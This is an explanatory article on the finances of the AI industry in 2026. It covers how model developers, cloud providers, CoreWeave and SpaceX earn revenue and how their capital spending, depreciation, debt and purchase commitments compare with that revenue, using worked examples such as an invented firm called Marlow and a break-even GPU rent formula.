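# How AI companies make money, and why their spending outruns it: cloud rental, subscriptions, usage fees and advertising

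## How money moves through the AI industry, and three ways to measure the gap

Artificial intelligence companies sell the use of large computer models that write text, produce software and carry out tasks. The industry has three main kinds of firm. Model developers build the models, which is called training, and run them to answer users, which is called inference. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Cloud providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, own data centres and rent out computing power. Chip makers, chiefly Nvidia, sell the GPUs on which developers train and run most models. These roles overlap. Google also develops models and sells advertising, and Amazon has its own chip, Trainium.

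Sales and spending both grew fast at all three kinds of firm in 2026. Several of the largest firms paid out more cash than they took in, and some committed to pay suppliers far more than customers had committed to pay them. This excess of spending over income is the spending gap. A firm can look healthy on one measure of the gap and badly stretched on another.

### One payment, several firms

Suppose a business pays Anthropic $100 to use Claude. Anthropic spends $50 of that on computing power from a cloud provider, which spends $30 of the $50 on Nvidia chips. These numbers are made up, but the share Anthropic spends on computing is realistic. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), an account of the prospectus Anthropic filed before offering shares to the public.

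Each firm books the money it receives as revenue, so Anthropic records $100, the cloud provider $50 and Nvidia $30. Adding these up gives $180 of "AI revenue", but only $100 came from outside the chain. To avoid double counting, one can count only what final customers pay, or what each firm keeps after paying the next (here $50, $20 and $30).

One such link is on public record. SpaceX, the rocket company, also owns data centres, and it disclosed in its prospectus that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The same payment is a cost in Anthropic's accounts and revenue in SpaceX's.

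A cloud provider has to buy chips and put up a building before it can rent anything out, so Nvidia may be paid years before enough users have paid to cover the cost. For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres, and an operating profit of $77.5 billion. About $60.1 billion of the data-centre sales went to "hyperscale" customers, the largest operators of data centres, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing.

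If fewer users arrive than those buyers expect, the buyers bear most of the loss. In *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War*, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital wrote, "My CapEx is my risk and your benefit" (CapEx is capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets). Nvidia also carries some risk, since by October it had promised $390 billion to its suppliers, up from $279 billion. Some suppliers also invest in their own customers, so some of the money moves in a circle.

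### Four ways to charge

Cloud providers mostly make money by renting computing capacity to model developers and other businesses. For AI work, the rental unit is the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. The provider's costs depend on what it paid for chips, buildings and power, and an idle chip costs nearly as much to own as a busy one.

Consumers and office workers are familiar with the monthly fee. The subscriber or their employer pays a fixed amount, while the seller's cost depends on how much the subscriber uses the model.

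Under usage-based pricing, the customer, usually a business, pays for each token (a piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word) or each task. The seller's costs rise with sales, but it still has to secure computing power in advance. Anthropic earned about $13.1 billion of its $16.28 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 from businesses that pay this way (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

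With advertising, the advertiser pays instead of the user. Most advertisers in ChatGPT bid for clicks or for results such as a purchase, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The cost of running the model depends on how much people use it, whether or not they click on an ad. OpenAI also earns money from subscriptions and usage fees, and shows ads only to users on its Free and Go plans, according to *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026).

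### Revenue and run rate

Revenue is what a firm earns by delivering its service over a given period. A customer who pays $120 in January for a year's subscription adds $10 of revenue a month, although the cash arrives all at once.

Young firms prefer to announce a run rate, which is recent income scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's formula, as Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, described it, is:

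run rate = 13 × (usage fees of the past 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription fees)

Thirteen periods of 28 days make 364 days, about a year. At the end of October 2026 the formula gave about $81 billion. Anthropic's actual revenue for July to September was $16.956 billion, or about $68 billion at an annual rate. Sacra, a company that researches private firms, put the revenue from Anthropic's larger customers at $26.1 billion over the twelve months to September, or 74 per cent of the total, which implies total revenue of about $35 billion for those twelve months.

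So $35 billion, $68 billion and $81 billion are all accurate figures for Anthropic's "annual" revenue. They differ because the company was growing so fast that its revenue in the latest month was much higher than its monthly average. A run rate is useful for showing a firm's current pace of revenue, but it assumes customers will keep spending at that pace for a year, and customers who pay by use have not agreed to do that.

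### A profit and an empty bank account

An invented firm, a small model developer called Marlow, helps explain the other terms. On 1 January it buys $200 million of GPUs. Over the year its customers pay it $100 million in cash. It spends $30 million on electricity and extra rented computing, and $20 million on staff and research.

The $200 million is capital expenditure because the chips will be useful for years. The other $50 million is running cost because it paid for things Marlow had used up by December. Accountants spread the price of the chips over the years they expect the chips to last, instead of subtracting it all from the first year's sales. The amount counted each year is called depreciation. If Marlow expects the chips to last five years, depreciation is $40 million a year. Its costs for the year are then $50 million in running costs and $40 million in depreciation, or $90 million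 in total, and it reports an operating profit of $10 million.

Its bank balance looks very different. Customers paid $100 million and running costs took $50 million, so cash from operations was $50 million. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital expenditure. Marlow's capital expenditure was $200 million, so its free cash flow was -$150 million. Negative free cash flow is called cash burn, and Marlow has to cover it with savings, loans or the sale of new shares.

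The profit also depends on a guess about how long the chips will last. If the guess were four years instead of five, depreciation would be $50 million and the profit would be zero, but the cash would not change.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. If all Marlow's chips serve customers, that cost is $30 million plus $40 million, and the gross margin is 30 per cent. But a model developer also uses chips for training, which it counts as research. Classifying more of its computing as research raises its gross margin without reducing its total spending. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, but Sacra cautioned that this ratio does not establish a gross margin, because the spending covers more than serving customers.

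Amazon is in Marlow's position on a vast scale. The company is profitable, but *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reported that its yearly free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in one year.

Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), but Tully calculated that it had positive free cash flow of $3.45 billion. Some of its costs, such as pay in shares, use no cash. It also bought only $482 million of equipment, since it rented most of its computing power.

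### Promises in both directions

Renting keeps capital expenditure low, but a provider that has to build a data centre first will usually want a long contract. A purchase commitment is a contract to buy computing power in future, and the buyer often owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. Hardly any of the committed money appears in this year's profit or cash flow.

Contracts vary widely in how firmly they bind the buyer. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX comes to about $45 billion over three years at the full rate. But under the terms SpaceX published, either side could end it on 90 days' notice, so the amount certain at any moment was closer to $4 billion. Other contracts are much stricter. Tully counted seven infrastructure deals worth $630 billion in Anthropic's prospectus, and Anthropic cannot cancel 70 per cent of that, or about $441 billion.

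A company's backlog, which filings call "remaining performance obligations", is the revenue that customers have contracted to pay but that the company has not yet earned. Kahn reported that Anthropic's backlog was about $10.8 billion in June 2026. Its purchase commitments and leases, by contrast, came to about $895.4 billion, including some it signed after the end of September.

### Three measures of the gap

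A spending gap can be measured in three ways. An operating loss is the amount by which a year's running costs, including research and depreciation, exceed that year's revenue. Cash burn is capital expenditure minus cash from operations. Commitments beyond backlog are what a firm has promised to pay its suppliers minus what its customers have promised to pay it.

In Marlow's second year, the three measures of the gap give conflicting results. The firm buys no chips. A rival cuts its prices and Marlow's revenue drops to $80 million, while its running costs stay at $50 million and depreciation at $40 million. In December, hoping that business will improve, Marlow signs a large contract for computing power.

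| Marlow, in $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 80 |
| Operating profit or loss | +10 | −10 |
| Free cash flow | −150 | +30 |
| Purchase commitments at year end | 60 | 500 |
| Backlog at year end | 90 | 100 |
| Commitments beyond backlog | none | 400 |

In year 1 Marlow makes a profit, and its customers have promised to pay it more than it has promised to pay its suppliers, but it spends $150 million more cash than it takes in. In year 2 the business is clearly worse, yet it takes in more cash than it spends because it is using chips it has already paid for. The December contract may be the most dangerous thing Marlow has done in either year, but signing it doesn't change that year's loss or cash flow.

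The operating loss is probably the best guide to whether a firm's current sales cover its current costs, if one accepts the firm's depreciation figures. It is also much steadier than the net loss, the figure at the bottom of the accounts. Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter of 2026 was $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of that came from changes in the value of convertible notes (loans that the lender can exchange for shares) and similar instruments. When a company's shares become more valuable, so does the right to exchange a loan for them, and accountants record that increase as a loss to the company even though no cash leaves it.

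Without such items, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million. It also published an "adjusted" operating profit of $2.46 billion for the same three months, which leaves out pay in shares and the cost of matching employees' donations to charity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

Cash burn is harder to manipulate because it doesn't depend on estimates of how long a chip will last, and it shows how much outside money a firm needs. But it can mislead about a firm's health, because it rises when the firm builds and falls when the firm neglects to invest.

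Commitments beyond backlog are the hardest measure to interpret, because the commitments span many years and a backlog leaves out customers who have signed nothing but will very likely keep paying. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter alone was larger than its backlog at the end of June. Most of its income comes from customers who are free to leave, so counting only the contracts makes the company look poorer than it is.

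Rijo described the $895.4 billion as spending over the next two decades. Spread evenly, that would be around $45 billion a year, less than Anthropic's current revenue. But the bills may not arrive evenly, and Anthropic also has salaries and other costs to pay. Even before the company published that total, Williams (2026) judged in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic's annual revenue would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its promised spending.

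## Amazon, Microsoft and Google: renting out computing power on a large scale

Much of the money that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to spend will go to cloud providers. The three largest are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Together they took in about $110 billion from July to September 2026. But Amazon and Alphabet spent more cash in those three months than they brought in, while Microsoft had billions left over.

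### What a cloud customer buys

The most basic service a cloud provider sells is raw computing capacity. The customer rents machines fitted with AI chips and runs its own software on them. Model developers mostly buy this service because they have their own models.

A business that doesn't want to manage chips can pay for a hosted model instead. Amazon's Bedrock service runs models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others on Amazon's machines, and the customer pays by the token. The cloud provider usually shares that money with the model's developer. Amazon (2026) reported with its third-quarter results that Bedrock handled nearly 17 times as many tokens as a year earlier, while the largest American companies spent nearly seven times more on it. The figures cover different groups of customers, but they are consistent with a falling price per token.

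Cloud providers also sell finished software that uses a model, such as security tools, office assistants and kits for building agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). In Google's *Q4 earnings call*, the chief executive divided the company's range into infrastructure, platform and AI products, and described only the AI products as "high-margin". Chip rental probably earns lower margins because customers can get the same Nvidia chip elsewhere and compare prices, which is much harder to do with software.

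Selling one cloud service also leads to sales of others. Google Cloud's head, Thomas Kurian, told investors that a customer who builds an agent needs computing power to run it, storage for its memory and a database for it to consult (Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). A cloud provider may therefore accept a thin margin on chips if they bring in customers for its other services.

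### Paying by the hour or for years

Customers can rent computing power on demand, paying by the hour and stopping at any time, or reserve it at a lower price by promising to pay for one or more years.

Suppose a GPU-hour costs $4 on demand and $2.50 with a three-year reservation (both prices are made up). A customer who reserves the chip pays for every hour of the three years, even when it is idle, while one who rents on demand pays only for the hours used. Reserving is therefore cheaper if the chip is busy more than 62.5 per cent of the time (2.50 ÷ 4). It would save money for a developer serving millions of users, but not for a firm trying out an idea for a week.

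On-demand rental earns the cloud provider more per hour, but the provider loses money when its computers aren't rented. A reservation moves that risk to the customer, but the provider then depends on the customer still being able to pay in the third or even the tenth year, since the biggest contracts reserve data centres that nobody has built yet. A provider's backlog includes reservations but not most on-demand use.

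### Chips of their own

Nvidia kept about two-thirds of its revenue as operating profit in its latest quarter. So when a cloud provider buys $30,000 of Nvidia hardware, roughly $20,000 is Nvidia's profit. That gives Google and Amazon a reason to design their own chips. Google makes the TPU, or tensor processing unit, and Amazon makes Trainium.

In a hypothetical example, renting out a chip brings in $15,000 a year, and its power, building and staff cost $4,000. An Nvidia chip bought for $30,000 and used for six years adds $5,000 a year in depreciation, leaving a profit of $6,000, or a 40 per cent margin. If an in-house chip does the same work but costs $15,000, depreciation falls to $2,500 a year and the margin rises to 57 per cent. The provider could instead cut its rental price by more than a quarter and still make 40 per cent.

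But the in-house chip has to do the same work as the Nvidia chip. If it did only 70 per cent as much and rented for 70 per cent of the price, its margin would be 38 per cent, slightly lower than the Nvidia chip's. The provider must also pay its designers before it has any chips to rent out, and customers may have to adapt software they wrote for Nvidia chips.

Amazon uses both kinds. In its 2025 results, the company said, "We buy a lot of Nvidia," but added that customers would need "better price performance" to use AI widely (Constellation Research, *AWS Q3 revenue growth accelerates to 20%, best growth since 2022*).

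Google has gone further and now sells TPUs to outsiders, who could previously use them only in Google's own cloud. It also installs complete TPU systems in customers' data centres, and offers them through the software company Oracle and through Crux AI, which rents out AI computing. Haranas reported that Google has more than 100 significant TPU customers.

When Google sells a system instead of renting it out, the buyer provides the building and takes the risk that the chips sit idle, and Google gets its money around the time of delivery rather than over six years. But Google has to buy the parts first. Its inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Kurian told investors that all the TPU inventory was for contracts customers had already signed,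 according to a Chinese translation of the call, *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (网易, 2026). If so, Google should recover most of that cash fairly soon.

### The three clouds from July to September 2026

| $ billion | Amazon (AWS) | Microsoft (Azure) | Alphabet (Google Cloud) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | 46.0 | 33.2 | 30.7 |
| Growth in a year | 39% | 48% | 103% |
| Cloud operating profit | 17.8 | 40.6, for a wider segment | 11.1 |
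| Capital expenditure, whole company | 78.7 | 45.2 | 51.4 |
| Free cash flow, whole company | about −33.5 | about +18.6 | −9.1 |
| Capital expenditure planned for 2026 | about 220 | about 170 | 195 to 205 |

Azure's growth rate comes from Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results, and its revenue in dollars comes from Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Google Cloud's revenue and profit come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Amazon's capital expenditure comes from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), which counts leased equipment in the total.

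The columns are not fully comparable. Microsoft's $40.6 billion is the profit of a division that also sells Microsoft 365 office software and server licences, so outsiders can't tell from it how much Azure earns. Google Cloud's revenue also includes office software and the TPU systems that Google sells outright. Kurian said that growth without the TPU systems was "very, very strong", but gave no figure.

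Amazon's capital expenditure covers robots and satellites as well as AWS. Fitzgerald put the AWS part at $51.1 billion, which is 65 per cent of the total. (He wrote "over 73%", which doesn't match his own two figures.) By his dollar figure, AWS spent more on equipment and buildings in three months than it received from customers.

This spending is growing quickly. Amazon spent $128 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, and in February it planned to spend $200 billion in 2026. It now expects to spend $220 billion. Amazon and Alphabet have told investors to expect a further rise in 2027.

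### Why a profitable cloud runs out of cash

Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on equipment and buildings in the quarter. Depreciation reduced its profit by only $8.4 billion, and much of that was for purchases from earlier years. Alphabet spent or owed the other $43 billion without affecting that quarter's profit.

The gap is this wide because spending has grown so fast. About 65 per cent of what Alphabet spent on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the rest went on data centres, which it expects to last between seven and 40. Take a simpler provider whose equipment all lasts six years, and call this year's capital expenditure *C*. If its spending has doubled every year, as Alphabet's roughly has of late, its depreciation this year is:

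depreciation = (*C* ÷ 6) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32) ≈ 0.33 × *C*

So the provider spends three times as much cash on equipment as it subtracts from its profit. If it spent the same amount every year, after six years depreciation would equal *C*, closing the gap. Alphabet's depreciation was 16 per cent of its capital expenditure, partly because its buildings last longer than six years and partly because a company doesn't depreciate a data centre while it is under construction.

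So negative free cash flow may just mean that the provider is growing, but a healthy profit doesn't show that its chips will earn back their cost. Accountants usually charge the same depreciation in a chip's fifth year as in its first, while the rent it can earn probably falls as better chips come out. A provider will therefore look more profitable when most of its chips are new than when they are old. Google Cloud's margin rose from 23.7 to 36.2 per cent in a year, and some of that rise may not last.

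Alphabet's free cash flow of −$9.1 billion was partly due to a European fine of $5.2 billion and to unsold goods, which took up another $3.2 billion of cash. Neither has much to do with new data centres. Without them, free cash flow would have been about −$0.7 billion, a small shortfall for a company of this size. The next shortfall may be much bigger, because Alphabet has to spend between $63 billion and $73 billion in the last three months of the year to reach its own plan for 2026. Rijo reported that Alphabet raised $28.7 billion during the quarter by borrowing and $12.4 billion by selling new shares, and that it bought back no stock.

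Amazon's shortfall is harder to attribute to special items. It reported free cash flow of −$42.4 billion for the twelve months to September, most of it from the latest quarter. Its operations brought in $168.3 billion in cash over the twelve months, 29 per cent more than the year before, but it spent about $211 billion on property and equipment. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, conceded on the call with investors that it might be more convenient to spread such spending over 25 years, but said, "We can fund this plan."

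Either company could in principle have positive free cash flow again within months if it stopped building, but both have signed contracts for years of further purchases. Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, and another $130.5 billion of leases on data centres and energy that had not yet started, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. The commitments also cover things such as video rights, but most of the large items Rijo named are things data centres need (chips, servers and electricity).

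### Why Microsoft had cash left over

Microsoft's operations brought in $58 billion in the quarter (杨, 2026, in *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报*), compared with $42.3 billion at Alphabet. Microsoft also had the smallest capital expenditure of the three. It can pay for much of Azure's growth with money from office software, which needs far less equipment per dollar of sales.

Leases also helped Microsoft's free cash flow. Microsoft paid about $39.4 billion in cash for property and equipment (the $58 billion that came in minus the $18.6 billion left), but it reported capital expenditure of $45.2 billion. Such a difference usually comes from finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases on credit. Microsoft counts the full value of the building or equipment as capital expenditure when the lease begins, but pays for it in instalments. So about $6 billion of what it added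 probably took little cash in the quarter. Microsoft will have to pay that money later, so free cash flow looks better for a company that leases than for one that buys.

Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, also attributed the lower-than-predicted capital expenditure to outside firms delivering capacity late. The company cut its plan for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion for the same reason. Late delivery explains the capital expenditure better than it explains the cash. If Microsoft was leasing the missing capacity, as "third party capacity" suggests, it would have paid for it gradually anyway. The delay could still have saved cash in the quarter if Microsoft also held off buying chips for the unfinished buildings. But that saving would have been temporary, and Microsoft expected to spend more than $50 billion in the following quarter.

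Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) took the results as evidence that Microsoft's AI spending was paying off, but they are better evidence that Microsoft can afford it. Azure's 48 per cent growth does suggest that the spending is paying off, but free cash flow for the whole company is weak evidence of whether Azure covers its own costs.

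### Who has promised to pay

Microsoft's backlog was $677 billion in September 2026, up 73 per cent in a year. Much of it comes from a single customer, OpenAI. In January 2026, when the backlog was $625 billion, Microsoft said that OpenAI accounted for about 45 per cent of it, or roughly $281 billion.

The growth since September 2025 is even more concentrated. The backlog rose by about $286 billion over those twelve months. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Anthropic agreed in November to buy $30 billion, for a total of $280 billion. The two totals are close partly by chance, because customers used up old contracts and signed new ones all year, but without these two contracts the backlog would probably have grown very little.

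Alphabet's backlog was $567.7 billion, of which Google Cloud accounted for about $561 billion. Anthropic is a large customer of Google Cloud too, for TPUs. A contract with Crux AI, in which Google owns a minority stake, made up $16.8 billion of the total. Amazon named OpenAI among the customers that had recently signed new agreements with AWS. The three cloud companies therefore share their two biggest credit risks, OpenAI and Anthropic.

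If one of these developers could not pay, the cloud provider would not book a loss on the backlog itself, because it had never counted that money as revenue. It would still own or lease the chips, however, and depreciation and lease payments would continue. The effect on the provider would depend on whether other customers wanted the capacity. If the developer had failed because of its own mistakes, its users would go to a rival, which would need more chips. It would be much more dangerous if the developer had failed because businesses were paying less for AI in general, since every provider would then have spare capacity at the same time and rental prices would fall.

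Google expects to turn just over 55 per cent of its cloud backlog into revenue within 24 months, or about $154 billion a year. In the latest quarter, Google Cloud's revenue was running at $123 billion a year. If customers behind a fifth of that near-term backlog failed to pay, the remaining contracts would bring in no more than Google Cloud's current revenue. Google would also have sales to customers without long contracts, so its revenue might still grow, but it is buying chips for much faster growth.

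Alphabet has also given $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar promises for other companies' data centres and power equipment. Rijo explained that Google will have to pay some of the bills if the buildings' tenants don't. If an AI developer were both a Google customer and one of those tenants, its failure would cost Google revenue and leave Google paying the developer's rent. The cloud companies also own stakes in some of the developers, and those stakes would lose value at the same time.

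A provider in that position would have good reason to renegotiate instead of insisting on its contract, because a developer that pays half of what it promised, over twice the time, is worth more to it than a bankrupt one. This probably makes a sudden collapse less likely. It also means that $677 billion is closer to the most Microsoft can hope to receive from these contracts than to what it can count on.

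### More demand than supply, and a fall in the shares

All three companies say they could sell more computing power if they had it. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Microsoft's Hood told analysts. Jassy said Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that "Customers are gobbling it up". According to NetEase, Alphabet's chief executive said use of Google's Gemini 4 Argon model had climbed quickly in the two weeks since its launch, even though the company was short of computing power.

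Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent the day after it reported its results, wiping out about $500 billion of market value. Chittum called it the worst trading day in the company's history. Amazon's shares fell about 7 per cent after its report, and Microsoft's rose about 4 per cent.

Google Cloud had just doubled its sales, so the fall does not show that cloud demand is fake. Alphabet's overall revenue and earnings missed forecasts, and Search, the advertising business that pays for much of the building, grew by 12 per cent when analysts expected 15. Amazon missed forecasts too. Still, of the three companies, investors rewarded the one that had cash left over, and that seems unlikely to be a complete coincidence.

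The investors can be right to worry even if Hood and Jassy are right about demand. Demand exceeds supply at current prices, but that doesn't show how much a chip will earn in its fifth year. Some of the demand also comes from developers that pay partly with money from their own investors, so it could shrink quickly if those investors stopped funding them.

For now, though, there is good evidence of a shortage. AWS's operating margin rose from about 35 to about 39 per cent in a year, and Google Cloud's rose by even more. Margins should be falling if the providers had many idle chips. Alphabet also warned that Google Cloud's margin would come under pressure in the last quarter of 2026 because it would be renting more computing power from other companies. Google Cloud would have little reason to do that if it had plenty of spare chips.

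## CoreWeave and SpaceX: renting out AI chips

Amazon, Microsoft and Google can pay for chips with money from shopping, office software and advertising. CoreWeave sells little besides the use of its chips, and it buys them mostly with borrowed money. It is the best known of the "neoclouds", young firms that specialise in renting out GPUs. SpaceX began renting out GPUs almost by accident, with a data centre that its own engineers struggled to use. CoreWeave rents mainly on long contracts and SpaceX on short ones, so a fall in the price of a GPU-hour would reduce SpaceX's income first.

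### How CoreWeave turns a contract into a data centre

CoreWeave first signs a customer, often a model developer or a larger technology company, to a contract lasting several years. The contract is "take-or-pay", so the customer owes rent even on chips it doesn't use. CoreWeave then borrows against the contract to buy and install the GPUs, and repays the loan from the rent. The chips are collateral, so the lenders can seize them if CoreWeave stops paying.

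Lenders often use a delayed draw facility, a loan in which they promise the whole sum at the start and let the company draw it in pieces as it installs the equipment. CoreWeave (2026) announced a $3.1 billion facility with its results for April to June, and described it as the first of its kind that banks had offered to a broad group of investors.

For example, a chip might cost $50,000 to buy and install (the numbers here are made up, apart from the interest rate). The owner puts in $10,000 and borrows $40,000 at 8.3 per cent, to be repaid in five equal yearly payments of about $10,100. The customer pays $2.50 an hour for every hour of the year, or $21,900. Electricity, the building and staff cost $1 an hour, or $8,760. After these costs and the loan payment, the owner has about $3,000 a year left, so it recovers its $10,000 in a little over three years and owns the chip debt-free after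 five.

If the customer goes bankrupt after three years, the owner still owes about $18,000 on the chip and needs a new customer paying $2.15 an hour to cover the loan payment and running costs. If the going rent is $1.50, the chip earns $4,380 a year after running costs, less than half the $10,100 loan payment. Without the original customer, repayment depends on what others will pay to rent a three-year-old chip.

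CoreWeave pays roughly 8.3 per cent a year in interest on its debt. In the first half of 2026, its net interest expense was $1.18 billion, while its debt grew from $21.4 billion to $35.1 billion.

### An operating profit that interest wipes out

CoreWeave's revenue from July to September 2026 was $3.66 billion, up 168 per cent from a year earlier, and its operating profit was $207 million. But it had a net interest expense of $846 million and a net loss of $709 million, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026), which drew on the company's filing. CoreWeave expects interest of $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion in the last three months of the year.

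The full accounts for the previous quarter give a clearer picture of where the money goes.

| CoreWeave, April to June 2026 | $ million | Per $1 of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2,575 | 1.00 |
| Depreciation and amortisation | 1,393 | 0.54 |
| Other operating costs | 1,231 | 0.48 |
| Net interest | 640 | 0.25 |
| Loss before tax and other items | 689 | 0.27 |

By the third quarter, CoreWeave's loss on the same basis had shrunk to about 17 cents per dollar of revenue. So its margins are improving as it grows, although its net loss is getting bigger.

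CoreWeave's cash burn is much larger than its losses. In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $3.7 billion and it spent $14.1 billion on property and equipment. For the full year, it plans capital expenditure of $37 billion to $39 billion, nearly three times its expected revenue of about $13 billion.

The case for CoreWeave's heavy spending is its backlog, which stood at $132.5 billion at the end of September, about ten times this year's revenue. CoreWeave defines backlog more broadly than usual, adding other amounts it expects to earn from committed customers. It also has to build most of the capacity before it can collect this money. In September it had contracts for over 4.6 gigawatts of electrical power, but only about 1.7 gigawatts was active.

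In late 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a $6.5 billion expansion of CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI and a six-year deal with Meta worth up to $14.2 billion, along with large deals with Microsoft and Google. No customer then accounted for more than 35 per cent of the backlog, down from 85 per cent at the start of that year, according to Alpha Spread's *Q3-2025 Earnings Call* (2025). The backlog has more than doubled since, so each customer's share has probably changed. OpenAI is also one of the main credit risks for the big cloud providers, but CoreWeave has much less other income to fall back on than they do.

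One bad contract could do damage beyond the loan attached to it, because most of CoreWeave's debt isn't tied to a single set of assets. Of the $35.1 billion the company owed in June, $31.4 billion was "recourse" debt, which gives the lender a claim on more than the particular assets it financed.

Customers also finance some of the building by paying early. In June, CoreWeave held $9.7 billion for services it had yet to deliver, and in November it expected about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits within three months. CoreWeave pays no ordinary interest on that money, but it has to deliver computing power in return, and it won't be paid again when it does.

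### How SpaceX came to have chips to spare

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, built a data centre called Colossus 1 in Memphis for its chatbot, Grok. SpaceX, which Musk also runs, absorbed xAI early in 2026 and took over its chips. Constantin (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX's engineers then had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to the company's other data centres, because of delays on the links and mismatched chips. When thousands of GPUs train one model, they have to exchange results constantly, and the slowest ones hold up the rest. A tenant that uses Colossus 1 without linking it to other data centres, for instance to answer users' questions, can avoid much of this trouble.

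This was the site Anthropic rented for $1.25 billion a month. In May, Musk described the contract as a 180-day lease and wrote, "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." SpaceX cited the 90-day exit to argue that it did not have to file the agreements with the US securities regulator.

The terms have since changed. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings. Under the June terms, either side could give notice from about August 2026 and leave by early November. Anthropic's October prospectus covered two agreements, worth about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Neither side can give notice on the first until January 2027 or on the second until March, so the first can end in April at the earliest and the second at the end of May.

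At the start of December, Anthropic was therefore committed to four to six more months of rent, which would cost $12 billion to $19 billion at the full rate. That is much more than the about $4 billion under the June terms, but still a much weaker commitment than CoreWeave gets from its customers. SpaceX can't count on the rent beyond next spring, but it can raise the price or take the chips back.

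Google also rents AI chips, although it has its own chips and data centres. In June it agreed to pay about $30 billion to use roughly 110,000 Nvidia GPUs until June 2029, EconoTimes reported. That is about $10.40 per GPU-hour if the rental lasts all 36 months.

SpaceX now gets more than half its revenue from renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in July to September, more than its Starlink satellite internet service took in. That total includes revenue from Grok and Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX bought, as well as rent.

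SpaceX has to choose between renting out its chips and using them to develop its own models. At $10 per GPU per hour, an experiment that uses 10,000 GPUs for a month costs about $73 million in lost rent. Udinmwen reported that Musk had warned engineers that wasting GPUs could get them fired, and that renting out chips might be more profitable than developing new AI.

### The break-even rent

The owner of a chip needs to know how much rent would cover all its costs. The formula is:

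break-even rent = installed cost ÷ (8,760 × years of life × share of hours rented) + interest + running cost

A year has 8,760 hours, so the first part spreads the chip's price over the hours customers pay for. Interest and running costs are also per rented hour.

Suppose again that a chip costs $50,000 installed and customers rent it 80 per cent of the time. Interest comes to $0.36 per rented hour and running costs to $0.40. If the chip lasts five years, it is rented for 35,040 hours, so its price adds $1.43 per hour and the break-even rent is $2.19. If it lasts only three years, the break-even rent rises to $3.14.

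These inputs probably understate the costs of a company like CoreWeave. For every dollar of depreciation in the June quarter, CoreWeave had another $0.88 of operating costs and $0.46 of interest. It depreciates its servers over six years. A $50,000 chip that lasts six years and is rented 80 per cent of the time has depreciation of $1.19 per paid hour. At CoreWeave's proportions, operating costs and interest would add about $1.60 per paid hour, instead of $0.76.

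| Life of the chip | Break-even with $0.76 of other costs | Break-even with $1.60 of other costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $4.33 | $5.16 |
| 3 years | $3.14 | $3.98 |
| 4 years | $2.54 | $3.38 |
| 5 years | $2.19 | $3.02 |
| 6 years | $1.95 | $2.79 |

The right-hand column may be somewhat too high, since a fast-growing company pays for buildings and staff before they bring in revenue. The $50,000 is also an assumption, and newer chips may cost considerably more.

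CoreWeave seems to charge low rents. It expects to end 2026 with a revenue run rate of $20 billion to $21 billion and more than 1.85 gigawatts of active power, which works out to revenue of about $1.26 an hour for each kilowatt. A modern GPU uses very roughly 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, so CoreWeave would earn between $1.90 and $2.50 per GPU-hour, less than a quarter of what Google pays SpaceX.

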